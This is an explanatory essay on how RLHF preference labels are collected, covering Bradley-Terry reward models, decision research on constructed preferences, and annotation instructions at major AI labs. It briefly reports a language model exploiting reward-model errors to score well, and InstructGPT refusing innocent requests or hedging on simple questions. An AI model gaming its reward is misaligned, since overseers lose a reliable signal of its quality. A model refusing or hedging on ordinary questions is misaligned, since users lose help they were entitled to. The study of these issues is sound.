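# Standards for eliciting human preference data in RLHF annotation

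## How preference labels are collected and turned into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. For example, a program cannot easily check whether a reply to a worried patient strikes the right tone. Developers therefore recruit annotators to read two answers to the same request and record which is better, which produces a preference label. They train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels so that it can score new answers. They then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

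Along with the two answers, an annotator gets a question, instructions, a screen, a response scale, an order of items and often a time limit, which together make up the instrument. Decision researchers have found that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind (a constructed preference). If annotators do this too, the instrument helps shape the judgement that developers want to record, so anyone who uses the data has reason to ask how the project designed the instrument.

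### From two answers to a score

The modern form of the method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then showed them pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program attempting it. The contractors picked the better clip, marked the two as equal, or marked that they could not compare them, taking three to five seconds on an average pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

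Researchers then applied the same loop to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), evaluators chose the best summary of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict the odds that they would choose a given summary, and reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to produce summaries that scored highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established the recipe that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as canonical. Developers first train a model on good example answers, so that it replies to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Next they sample two or more answers to each prompt, collect labels and train the reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes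 the high-scoring ones more likely.

In that last stage, the language model can learn to score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from its score that grows as the language model moves away from the version they started with.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep updating their preference data, safety policies and reward models. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches. He puts the price of a smaller contract at around $500,000 and says the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. He estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Because of this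 difference, AI models now do much of the labelling, and for mathematics and code developers can often train on an automatic check of the answer. However, Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most model providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about how they do it.

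### The formula that links choices to scores

Annotators supply choices and a reward model outputs scores. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

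Developers fit the reward model's scores, r, to the annotators' choices. For each label they compute a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model scored the rejected answer higher, and they adjust the model to lower the average loss. If 70% of annotators choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

Adding ten to both answers' reward scores doesn't change the prediction of which one people will prefer, which is why Liu and colleagues say that paired choices can identify only reward differences. A high score therefore means that an answer tends to be preferred to the alternatives, which may all be poor. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer in a pair can be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the other.

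Anyone who fits this formula assumes that one stable score underlies every label. When two annotators disagree, or one of them changes her mind, the formula treats the difference as chance variation around that score. This was easier to accept in 2017 because Christiano and colleagues could check their results against a true reward for the games and most of the robot tasks, whereas no true reward exists for two replies to a patient. Even with that check, they assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes on easy pairs as well as hard ones.

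People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different attribute decides each comparison, but the formula cannot represent this cycle because it gives each response a single score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles, along with differences between annotators, among the ways in which real choices violate the formula's assumption. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the formula a local approximation and notes that labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity and the task instructions. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it uses the same formula.

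### Two answers about blood pressure tablets

Suppose a user writes that his blood pressure readings are now normal and asks whether he should stop taking his tablets. Answer A is long and warm. It congratulates him, explains how diet and exercise help, and suggests that he keep measuring if he decides to stop. It doesn't mention that stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Answer B is three short sentences with no warmth. It says that the tablets may be the reason the readings are normal, that stopping them suddenly can be dangerous, and that he should see his doctor before changing anything.

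B is correct. NHS Central East ICB, a local health body in England, advises patients on its *blood pressure* page to speak to a GP before stopping medication. The danger is rebound hypertension, in which pressure climbs above its level before treatment. *Approach and Management of Hypertension After Kidney Transplantation* links it especially to sudden withdrawal of clonidine and beta-blockers, two common kinds of blood pressure medicine. But some patients can come off their tablets, so a flat "never stop" would also be a bad answer. The review *Withdrawal of antihypertensive medication* describes a large study that followed patients for five years. Those who had stopped, and whose doctors had not advised them to restart, had fewer cardiovascular events than patients who remained hypertensive. An annotator who does not know about rebound hypertension will find nothing wrong with A, because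 its fault is an omission.

In a hypothetical example, annotators from the same pool are randomly assigned to one of two screens. Both screens show the same pair of answers and ask "Which response is better?", but the second adds a line asking annotators to check for missing safety information. 70% of annotators choose A on the first screen, compared with 40% on the second.

| Labels used for training | Share choosing A | Implied r(A) − r(B) |
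|---|---|---|
| First screen only | 70% | +0.85 |
| Second screen only | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both, in equal parts | 55% | +0.20 |
| One quarter first, three quarters second | 47.5% | −0.10 |

The first screen produced a clear win for A and the second a moderate win for B. Pooling their labels in equal parts puts A ahead by 0.20, a mild preference that neither screen measured. Collecting more labels does not fix this. With 1,000 labels, the 95% interval around the pooled gap runs from roughly +0.1 to +0.3, so the estimate is more precise but still far from either screen's result. The winner also depends on the mix. If fewer than a third of the labels come from the first screen, B moves ahead, and a project could cross that threshold halfway through a contract by updating its software.

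The next stage of training can magnify the difference. Under the penalty described above, the mathematically ideal language model multiplies its original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap / τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, labels from the first screen multiply the odds of A by about 4,800, the pooled labels multiply them by about 7, and labels from the second screen divide them by about 58. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the direction is the same, so a line of text on the screen determines whether training raises or lowers the odds of A.

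A real project would usually collect a few labels on each of thousands of pairs rather than hundreds on one pair, and the reward model would learn which features the preferred answers share. Labels from the first screen would therefore lead it to give higher scores to warmer and longer answers, even on topics such as tax or car repair.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general theory of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as any information that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, the screen, the annotator's identity and the criteria the annotator had in mind are all hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others once all the contexts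 are mixed together. With just two answers, this is the pooled share, so A comes first at 55%. This voting rule follows from the training formula, and nobody on the project chose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters looked for the more helpful answer in one part of the dataset and the less harmful answer in another. A reward model trained on both parts receives no information about which aim each label reflects. They instead trained a model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer, and it detected the conflict between the two aims. This method is useful for existing data. For new data, it is easier to store with each label which screen and instructions the annotator saw.

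For a medical question, it seems right to prefer the second screen and throw away the first set of labels. But justifying that choice requires an argument about what the labels are for, and a similar line on a screen for comparing poems might only make annotators suspicious.

### The choices behind a label

Every annotation project settles the following points, on purpose or by default:

- Who judges: clinicians, trained contractors or members of the public.
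- Which answers to pair: a close match or an easy one, from the same model or from different models.
- The question: which answer is better, which is safer, or which the annotator would rather receive.
- The criteria: what annotators should look for, and what wins when warmth and correctness conflict.
- The scale: a forced choice, a choice with a tie, or degrees of preference.
- The order: which answer comes first, and how far into a session the pair turns up.
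- The time: how long annotators may take, and whether the pay rewards speed.
- The checks: how the project finds careless or inconsistent labels, and what it does with them.

Even a seemingly technical choice, such as which answers to pair, affects how much the instrument's wording can change the labels. Labels cost money, so projects prefer to ask about pairs whose outcome is uncertain, since a pair that everyone judges alike adds little information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those are also the pairs on which a change of wording shifts the labels most. The two screens above differ by about 1.25 units of reward, enough to move the share choosing A by 30 percentage points. The same change would move a pair that starts at 95% by only 11 points, to 84%.

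Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an early eight-point version that doesn't allow ties. Projects often reduce these answers to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference for A is recorded the same way as a judgment that B is unacceptable.

There is little public documentation of such choices. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because little research has examined how small interface changes affect users. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models learn from labels collected through a range of graphical interfaces, and that projects do not always document how they adjust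 for differences between annotators. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) surveys landmark RLHF papers and finds that their reasons for choosing annotators, instructions, checks and ways of combining labels were often partial, implicit or missing.

Coyne also argues that the right choice depends on the role annotators play. They may stand in for the developers and apply the developers' judgement to new cases. They may supply evidence about some fact, including what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. In the tablets example, annotators in the first role need to know the company's policy on medical advice. In the second role, they need to know about rebound hypertension to judge whether an answer is medically sound. If they are deciding on the public's behalf, a majority for the warm answer is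 harder to dismiss.

Deciding what role annotators play does not determine how to ask for their preferences. The same panel of clinicians, or the same representative sample of the public, can give different answers when the annotation screen changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that whether a label measures a preference at all comes before the question of how to combine many people's preferences. For each item on the list, a developer should be able to say, with evidence, whether changing it changes the labels, by how much, and why one set of labels deserves more trust.

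## Constructed preferences and the building code for measuring them

The idea that people form preferences while answering comes mainly from experiments in which two equivalent questions produced opposite answers. Economic theory rules out such reversals because it assumes that someone who prefers one option to another will show that preference however an experimenter asks about it. Decision researchers call this assumption procedure invariance. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews more than two decades of experiments that contradict it.

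### Preference reversals

In an early study, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered pairs of bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair was:

- Safe bet: an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Long shot: a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each chip was worth 25 cents, and either bet gained nine chips on average. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. In this pattern, called a preference reversal, the same person ranks the safe bet first when choosing and second when setting prices.

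The inconsistency can cost money. An experimenter could sell such a person the long shot at its high price, swap it for the safe bet, which the person prefers, and then buy the safe bet back at its low price. The person ends up with no bet and less money, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The form of the answer is part of the explanation. A price is a sum of money, so people who set one focus mostly on the sums they could win or lose. They seem to start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards, but not far enough. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the cash in some bets with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

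Choice tasks have their own bias, called the prominence effect. People who choose between two options give more weight to the most important attribute than people who adjust one option until it matches the other. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other participants were given the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people who choose look for a reason they can defend, and that being better on the most important attribute is an easy reason to defend.

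An annotator who labels a preference is also making a choice. If she thinks safety matters most in medical advice, she may pick answer B, the curt reply with the warning, for that reason alone. If she instead scored each answer out of ten, she might give A enough marks for warmth to make up for the missing warning. When the two formats give different results, a developer cannot simply trust the choices, because these experiments don't show that choices reveal the true preference and that the other method is biased.

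In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen reasons why preference reversals might not matter to economics, including that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They ran new experiments to rule these out, and the reversals remained. Researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently, but annotators face no market penalty when their judgements about the tone of a reply conflict.

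Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also checked whether reversals came from circular preferences, which the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent. Only 10% did, and the other 90% occurred because changing the method of asking changed the ranking. If preference labels resemble bets in this respect, a reward model that could represent cycles would not solve most of the problem.

Similar influences can affect answers to health questions, which are less artificial than bets. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein describe an experiment on how much people would pay to get rid of a migraine. Asking participants to first compare the amount with a randomly chosen number influenced their answers.

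### How people arrive at an answer

Survey researchers have a more general account of what happens between a question and an answer, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply it to the labelling of training data. It has four steps, which look like this for the two answers about blood pressure tablets:

1. Comprehension: the annotator works out what "better" means.
2. Retrieval: she recalls what she knows about blood pressure tablets.
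3. Integration: she weighs A's warmth against B's warning.
4. Mapping: she fits her judgement to the buttons, for example by deciding whether B is "slightly better" or "much better".

People can also go back a step. A button marked "much better" may make her reconsider what the question covers.

The account is useful because faults at different steps need different remedies. A finer response scale won't help an annotator who has never heard of rebound hypertension, because she has nothing to retrieve. If she knows about it but thinks the question is about friendliness, the problem is the wording.

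All four steps take effort, and people often take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. They may settle for the first reasonable option or use only what comes to mind most easily. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents do not read every option in a long list, and shortcuts become more common as a survey goes on. On the tablets pair, an annotator could satisfice by picking the longer answer. Satisficing is different from constructing a preference, which careful annotators also do. Better pay or a slower pace might reduce satisficing, but the annotator would still have to decide, perhaps for the first time, how much warmth should matter in medical advice.

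Some people have nothing to construct a preference from. The political scientist Philip Converse called the answers they give non-attitudes. For example, an annotator who is asked which of two proofs is more elegant, and can't follow either, will produce a label that reflects little except how the task is presented on the screen. An annotator who has never thought about the tone of medical advice, by contrast, may still care about kindness and health, and can build a judgement from those values.

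Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" button to people who lack a formed opinion. Some argue that it lets respondents skip questions they could answer with a little thought. Others argue that having no opinion is a valid answer and that forcing one lowers the quality of the data. Eckman and colleagues describe a labelling experiment in which half of the labellers had this option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This suggests that the button does little harm, but it is weaker evidence of how often labellers lack an opinion, since those who do can also click any label and move on.

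### Five criteria for a defensible method

Environmental economists met the same difficulty when they tried to value things that nobody buys or sells, such as a clean lake. Their usual method, contingent valuation, is to describe an improvement and ask people how much they would pay for it. In American law, the answers could help decide how much a polluter owed. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that people have strong values about nature but do not hold them as dollar amounts.

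In a 1979 experiment, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the two groups gave almost the same multiples. For a death caused by alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, which would make the loss about $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. People had fairly stable views about which deaths were worse, but the dollar amounts came from the question. Preference labels could be just as orderly and still depend partly on the instrument used to collect them.

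Gregory and colleagues therefore compare the designer of such a survey to an architect, who builds a defensible statement of value. The usual view had been closer to an archaeologist uncovering a value that already exists. A value that is built needs a standard other than whether it is genuine. Researchers would normally check a new measure against a known right answer, such as a market price, but no such price exists here. Gregory and colleagues instead propose judging the process by five criteria, all of which apply to the tablets example.

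The first requirement is to accommodate the many dimensions of value. A lake matters for its scenery, its wildlife and the jobs that depend on it, but people who give one overall judgement tend to use fewer of these attributes than they think they do. Gregory and colleagues want the survey to name the attributes, and they want the people affected to supply them, since experts may leave out something important. For the tablets pair, a project would ask patients as well as doctors what matters in such a reply. Annotators would then consider accuracy, missing warnings, clarity and warmth before making an overall choice.

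A good method should also minimise refusals. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents either refused to name a price or named zero while saying elsewhere that they valued the improvement strongly. The question itself was at fault, because many people object to paying for damage that somebody else caused. An annotator might similarly skip the tablets pair because she thinks no chatbot should answer it. A button for "neither answer is acceptable" would record her view instead of forcing her to guess. But pressing an annotator who has no view only produces a non-attitude.

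The third criterion is to exclude irrelevancies. People may put a higher value on a damaged habitat if they hate the company that damaged it, although blame was legally irrelevant to the size of the loss. In the tablets example, the order of the two answers on the screen is plainly irrelevant. Warmth is harder to classify because it doesn't affect whether the advice is medically sound, but it may affect whether a worried patient reads to the end and calls his doctor. The developer has to decide whether warmth counts and state that in the instructions.

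Next, the method should separate facts from values. Gregory and colleagues doubt that a survey can make every respondent an expert, since most people do not easily learn technical material. They would have experts supply the facts and ask respondents only what matters to them. For the tablets, a clinician would write a short note about the danger that answer A leaves out. Annotators would read it before weighing the omission against A's warmth. Without the note, the 70% who chose A on the first screen could include both people who value warmth highly and people who did not know anything was missing.

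Finally, the question should match what the study is meant to measure. When a factory pollutes a lake and the law requires the factory to pay, "How much would you pay?" is the wrong question for local residents because it limits their answers to what they can afford and implies that the bill is theirs. "Which response is better?" is also a weak question because "better" could mean more pleasant to read, more accurate, or better for the patient's health. A developer who cares about the patient's health should ask which response would leave the patient in better health.

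Gregory and colleagues also sketch a procedure that would meet the criteria. An analyst convenes between three and ten groups of three to seven people, who agree on a list of attributes. They score each attribute separately and give it a weight, and the analyst adds up the results. The analyst also checks that the answers are consistent. If someone says that an improvement in scenery matters twice as much as one in wildlife, and wildlife four times as much as jobs, then scenery should matter eight times as much as jobs. The last step is to vary the scores and weights to see which of them change the conclusion.

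This takes far more time per person than a survey, and fewer than 100 people would take part, instead of hundreds or thousands. An annotation project couldn't do it for every pair of answers, but it could do it once for a type of request, such as questions about medicines, and use the results to write the instructions. In 1992 the case for the procedure was still theoretical, because as far as Gregory and colleagues knew, nobody had used it to value an environmental resource.

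### The building code of 1999

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the architect comparison into a proposed building code for preferences. A building code for houses prohibits known faults, such as bad wiring, but lets the owner decide what the house is like. Their code describes faults that can arise while people construct a preference and gives guidelines for reducing them. They add that the guidelines must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction.

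One fault the code lists is avoiding tradeoffs, as Carenini and Poole (2002) explain in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, which brought the code to AI researchers. People want to make accurate decisions, but they also want to save effort, avoid unpleasant feelings and have a choice they can justify. Deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for kindness is hard and unpleasant, and an annotator can avoid it by looking at only one attribute.

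The code offers two remedies for this fault. One is swing weighting, which makes people consider how much each attribute varies between the options before they say how much it matters. Almost anyone would say that safety matters more than warmth in general, but if two answers differ trivially in safety and greatly in warmth, it may be reasonable to choose the warmer one. The other remedy is to show people the weights that their own judgements imply. Annotation software could show an annotator that in her last fifty choices she usually preferred a friendlier answer that lacked a warning to a less friendly one that included it, and let her say whether she meant to.

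Under the building code, a preference should come from what Payne and colleagues call "thorough processing of information (reason and reflection)". The process should also be transparent and proportionate to the importance of the question. By that standard, the tablets pair warrants a fact note and a few minutes' thought, but a pair of limericks does not.

Whether the code applies depends on whether the purpose is design or prediction. In design, the researcher wants to help people reach an informed and balanced judgement that fits their values, and so tries to remove the faults. In prediction, the researcher wants to forecast what people will choose in a real setting, and so should leave the faults in and copy that setting as closely as possible, because the same influences will affect the real choice. Market researchers call this context matching.

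For the tablets pair, the two purposes call for different screens. A developer with a design purpose wants to know which reply people would endorse once they understood the danger, so the second screen, with its line about missing safety information, suits this purpose better. A developer who wants to predict which reply users will rate highly should avoid that line, since users won't see it. Even the first screen is a poor match for real use, though, because an annotator compares two replies about a stranger's health, while a user sees one reply about his own.

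Prediction has the advantage that the developer can check it. If the prediction is that 70% of users will prefer A, a trial with real users can show whether they do. A design purpose has no such test, so the developer has to defend the process instead. A developer who never states the purpose can switch between the two defences, for example by calling the labels considered judgements when users dislike the model and real-world preferences when doctors dislike it.

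Carenini and Poole used the distinction to criticise two ideas that were popular in artificial intelligence research at the time. The first was to have a program ask a new user only a few questions, find earlier users who seemed similar and borrow their preferences. Carenini and Poole thought that this could work well for prediction. In design, however, they argued that if people form preferences by answering questions, asking fewer and simpler questions leaves those preferences less developed. Even if the borrowed preferences match those the user would have reached after a full interview, she may not understand or accept advice based on them because she never had the interview. Carenini and Poole note that Schwarz (1999) has similar ideas about public policy in *Defensible Preferences and the Public*, a commentary on the building code.

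The argument needs adjusting for preference annotation, because the person who answers the questions is usually not the one who receives the advice. An annotator who spends ten seconds on a pair has had little chance to construct a preference, so the developer gets a less considered judgement. The patient receiving the advice took no part in the process, so he also has no reason to accept the result as his own.

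The second idea was to learn preferences from behaviour, including people's overall choices between pairs of options, which is close to what a reward model does. Carenini and Poole argue that the same choice can mean different things depending on how the person made it. One annotator may choose B without considering tone because they reject every answer that lacks a safety warning, however good it is otherwise. Another may choose B because it comes out slightly ahead when they add up all the attributes. They conclude that learning from behaviour suits prediction. For design, a program would first have to work out which strategy the person was using.

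This is an argument from decision research, and Carenini and Poole ran no experiment to test it. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (Anderson and Clemen, 2013) describes an attempt to put the code into practice with two managers of oyster habitats. Anderson and Clemen first gave the managers a set of values and had them practise applying it to an unrelated problem. The managers then used the same techniques on a familiar decision of their own, and finally on the oyster habitats. Their final weights appeared free of the prominence effect. Anderson and Clemen call this a first step, which seems right, since a study of two people cannot show that the training made the difference. The order of the stages is still worth copying, because an annotator who learns the technique on easy material has less to learn when she reaches a hard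 pair.

### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, agrees that context often influences preferences but thinks that researchers have greatly overstated how much people construct them. People find it hard to judge the value of an attribute in isolation, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Some of the best-known experiments also used unusual tasks that favoured the effect under study. He argues that people have inherent preferences, which do not depend on context. They may even have them for things that do not exist yet, and discover them when they first encounter those things. Inherent preferences have the most influence when people experience something instead of reading a description of it.

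Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, take a middle position. A child who has never eaten chocolate has no preference between chocolate and broccoli, but she may have a disposition towards sweet things that determines which she prefers as soon as she tastes chocolate. They point out that experiments on preference construction also depend on such dispositions. An experimenter can make a product more popular by placing it between a cheaper one and a better one, but only because people already want low prices and high quality. They also criticize most of these studies for measuring immediate effects without checking whether they last.

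The constructionists' reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), argues that constructed preferences can be stable, because someone who builds a preference from the same materials in the same way will get the same result each time. Context can also influence how much people enjoy an experience, so their experience is not a reliable test of what they preferred all along. The reply also argues that Simonson's notion of an inherent preference is unclear. Kivetz and colleagues, who are sympathetic to him, concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent preference or a constructed one.

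A formula that Kivetz and colleagues take from Tversky and Simonson helps to explain why:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here V is the value that a person's choices reveal for option x in context S. The first part, v(x), is the same in every context. The second, g(x, S), comes from the context, and θ is its weight. In the tablets example, A led by 0.85 on the first screen and B led by 0.41 on the second. One explanation is that A has a stable lead of 0.22, which the first screen raises by 0.63 and the second lowers by 0.63. Another is that B has a stable lead of 0.41, the second screen has no effect, and the first shifts choices towards A by about 1.25. Any other stable lead would also fit, given suitable context effects, so collecting more labels from these two screens cannot show which answer people "really" prefer.

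One way to avoid this problem is to tell people what to value and see whether they can express it. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, asked 80 business students to imagine working for a company that sold ski holidays. Bar charts showed how much the company valued each level of price, slope quality and other attributes. The students earned a bonus for applying these values accurately, so they did not need to form their own preferences. The response format still affected answers, both in this study and in a second one with more complicated values. Students gave too much weight to an option's worst features, especially when choosing. This bias was small when they had to fill in a figure that made two holidays equally good, but they then gave far too much weight to the attribute they were filling in.

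This result partly supports Simonson. A preference reversal does not prove that a person had no preference, because people also distort values they have in front of them. Developers still need to be careful with the instrument. Annotators who stand in for the developers, the first of Coyne's roles, are in much the same position as the students, so the format can distort their labels even if the developers' policy is perfectly clear.

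Simonson's point about experience also helps to distinguish between the attributes of an answer. An annotator experiences the warmth of a reply as she reads it, so her label may reflect a fairly stable liking for that tone. But she does not experience what happens to a patient who stops taking his tablets, so her judgement of that risk depends much more on what she knows and what the screen brings to mind. A building code has most to offer for judgements of this second kind.

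### Who decides what to build

If the instrument helps construct the preference, its designer has some power over the result. Requiring annotators to check for missing safety information improves their judgement of the tablets pair and also moves them towards the answer a cautious developer would want. Gregory and colleagues admit that every method of eliciting values, including their own, affects those values, and that they cannot know exactly how.

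In work that Slovic discusses, the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised the same problem about informed consent in medicine. Doctors are supposed to provide information and leave the decision to the patient. But if patients form their preferences during the conversation, a doctor who explains the options is already helping to form them. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. This requires more back-and-forth than the usual consent procedure, and he offered no simple rules for it.

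Defenders of the code reply that leaving the process alone does not make it neutral. The first screen, which has no safety line, still steers people towards whatever is easiest to notice. Since some influence is unavoidable, it is better to choose it for stated reasons and leave a record that others can criticise. Slovic puts the position strongly: "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." On this view, a developer defending a label has to show that the annotator had the relevant facts, considered the attributes that matter and answered a question that suits the purpose, but need not claim that the label matches a preference the annotator had beforehand.

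That defence is only as good as the choice of facts and attributes, and a company could carefully document a rubric that favours its own products. Gregory and colleagues' best safeguard is to take the attributes from the people affected. A developer can also write two instruments that both meet the code and check whether they produce the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a type of incomplete preference that a person can resolve in exactly one way, typically after learning more or thinking further. The tablets pair may be an example, since most annotators might choose B on any reasonable screen once they know about the danger. For two poems, two equally careful instruments could lead the same annotators to opposite choices. Slovic accepts that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through. When the choices conflict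 in this way, the honest label is "no settled preference", and a developer who trains on either result is choosing the style of the poems for the annotators.

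## What developers' documents ask annotators to do

Four papers from 2022 and 2023 describe annotation in enough detail to compare the instruments. They cover OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early Anthropic assistant, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The models are long out of date, but the papers show how differently laboratories have asked what looks like the same question.

### What counts as better

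Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers used different priorities in training because a model that puts harmlessness first has to learn when to refuse, and it may start refusing innocent requests too. As a result, the reward model learned a different standard from the one used in the evaluation.

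When criteria conflict, the evaluation instructions require annotators to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They may choose the more helpful one if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. This resembles swing weighting, because annotators have to consider how far apart the two outputs are on each criterion. The two answers about blood pressure tablets concern medicine, so annotators should choose B, the curt reply with the warning. Under the training priorities, an annotator could defend A because it addresses the man's question at length.

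*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic let crowdworkers largely use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. The researchers hoped that data from a diverse crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking. In one task, workers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

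The instructions in the paper's appendix left workers less freedom than this suggests. A worker who had read the page of expanded guidance for the helpfulness task would have a reason to choose B. That page told workers to check specific claims and never to reward invented facts. It said the assistant should be humble on important or sensitive questions and encourage the user to seek expert advice. It also worked through examples, such as how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and explained which replies were good and which were terrible.

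DeepMind asked annotators to judge rule-breaking and preference separately when it trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and could show evidence from web searches. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets out 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". An annotator saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, annotators picked the best of several replies. The researchers consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about medical, legal and financial advice, which A and B might both break. They considered Sparrow right to decline some medical questions.

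So the tablets pair could go to A, to B or to neither, depending on whose instructions the annotator had.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions partly because they had told annotators to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They did not test their explanation by changing the instruction, and they call for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels and models.

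### Choosing annotators and checking their labels

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. The researchers also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive requests. They acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

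The screened annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. This was not a controlled comparison, so it does not show that screening lowers agreement, but it gives no sign that screening raises it. To save money, only one annotator labeled most training comparisons, so the data usually don't show where a second annotator would have disagreed.

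Anthropic selected workers for their writing. Its researchers looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They later compared the workers' choices with their own and found what they call poor agreement, about 63%, where chance would give 50%.

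They also found that agreement was a bad way to assess individual workers. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because their replies were harder to choose between. A project that dismisses its lowest scorers may therefore lose the people who label its hardest pairs. DeepMind's annotators instead completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks. Such checks can show that an annotator understands the question without requiring her to give the researchers' answer.

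In Meta's safety task, annotators chose between two replies and also recorded whether each was safe. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed that the safer reply would also be the one people prefer. They may be right, but nobody can test that belief on the filtered dataset, because it excludes the counterexamples.

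### From a mark on a scale to a training signal

InstructGPT's annotators rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked the four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs supplies 36 pairs for training. Because the annotators had just looked for particular faults, they may have given those faults more weight in the ranking than they would have in a simple choice between outputs.

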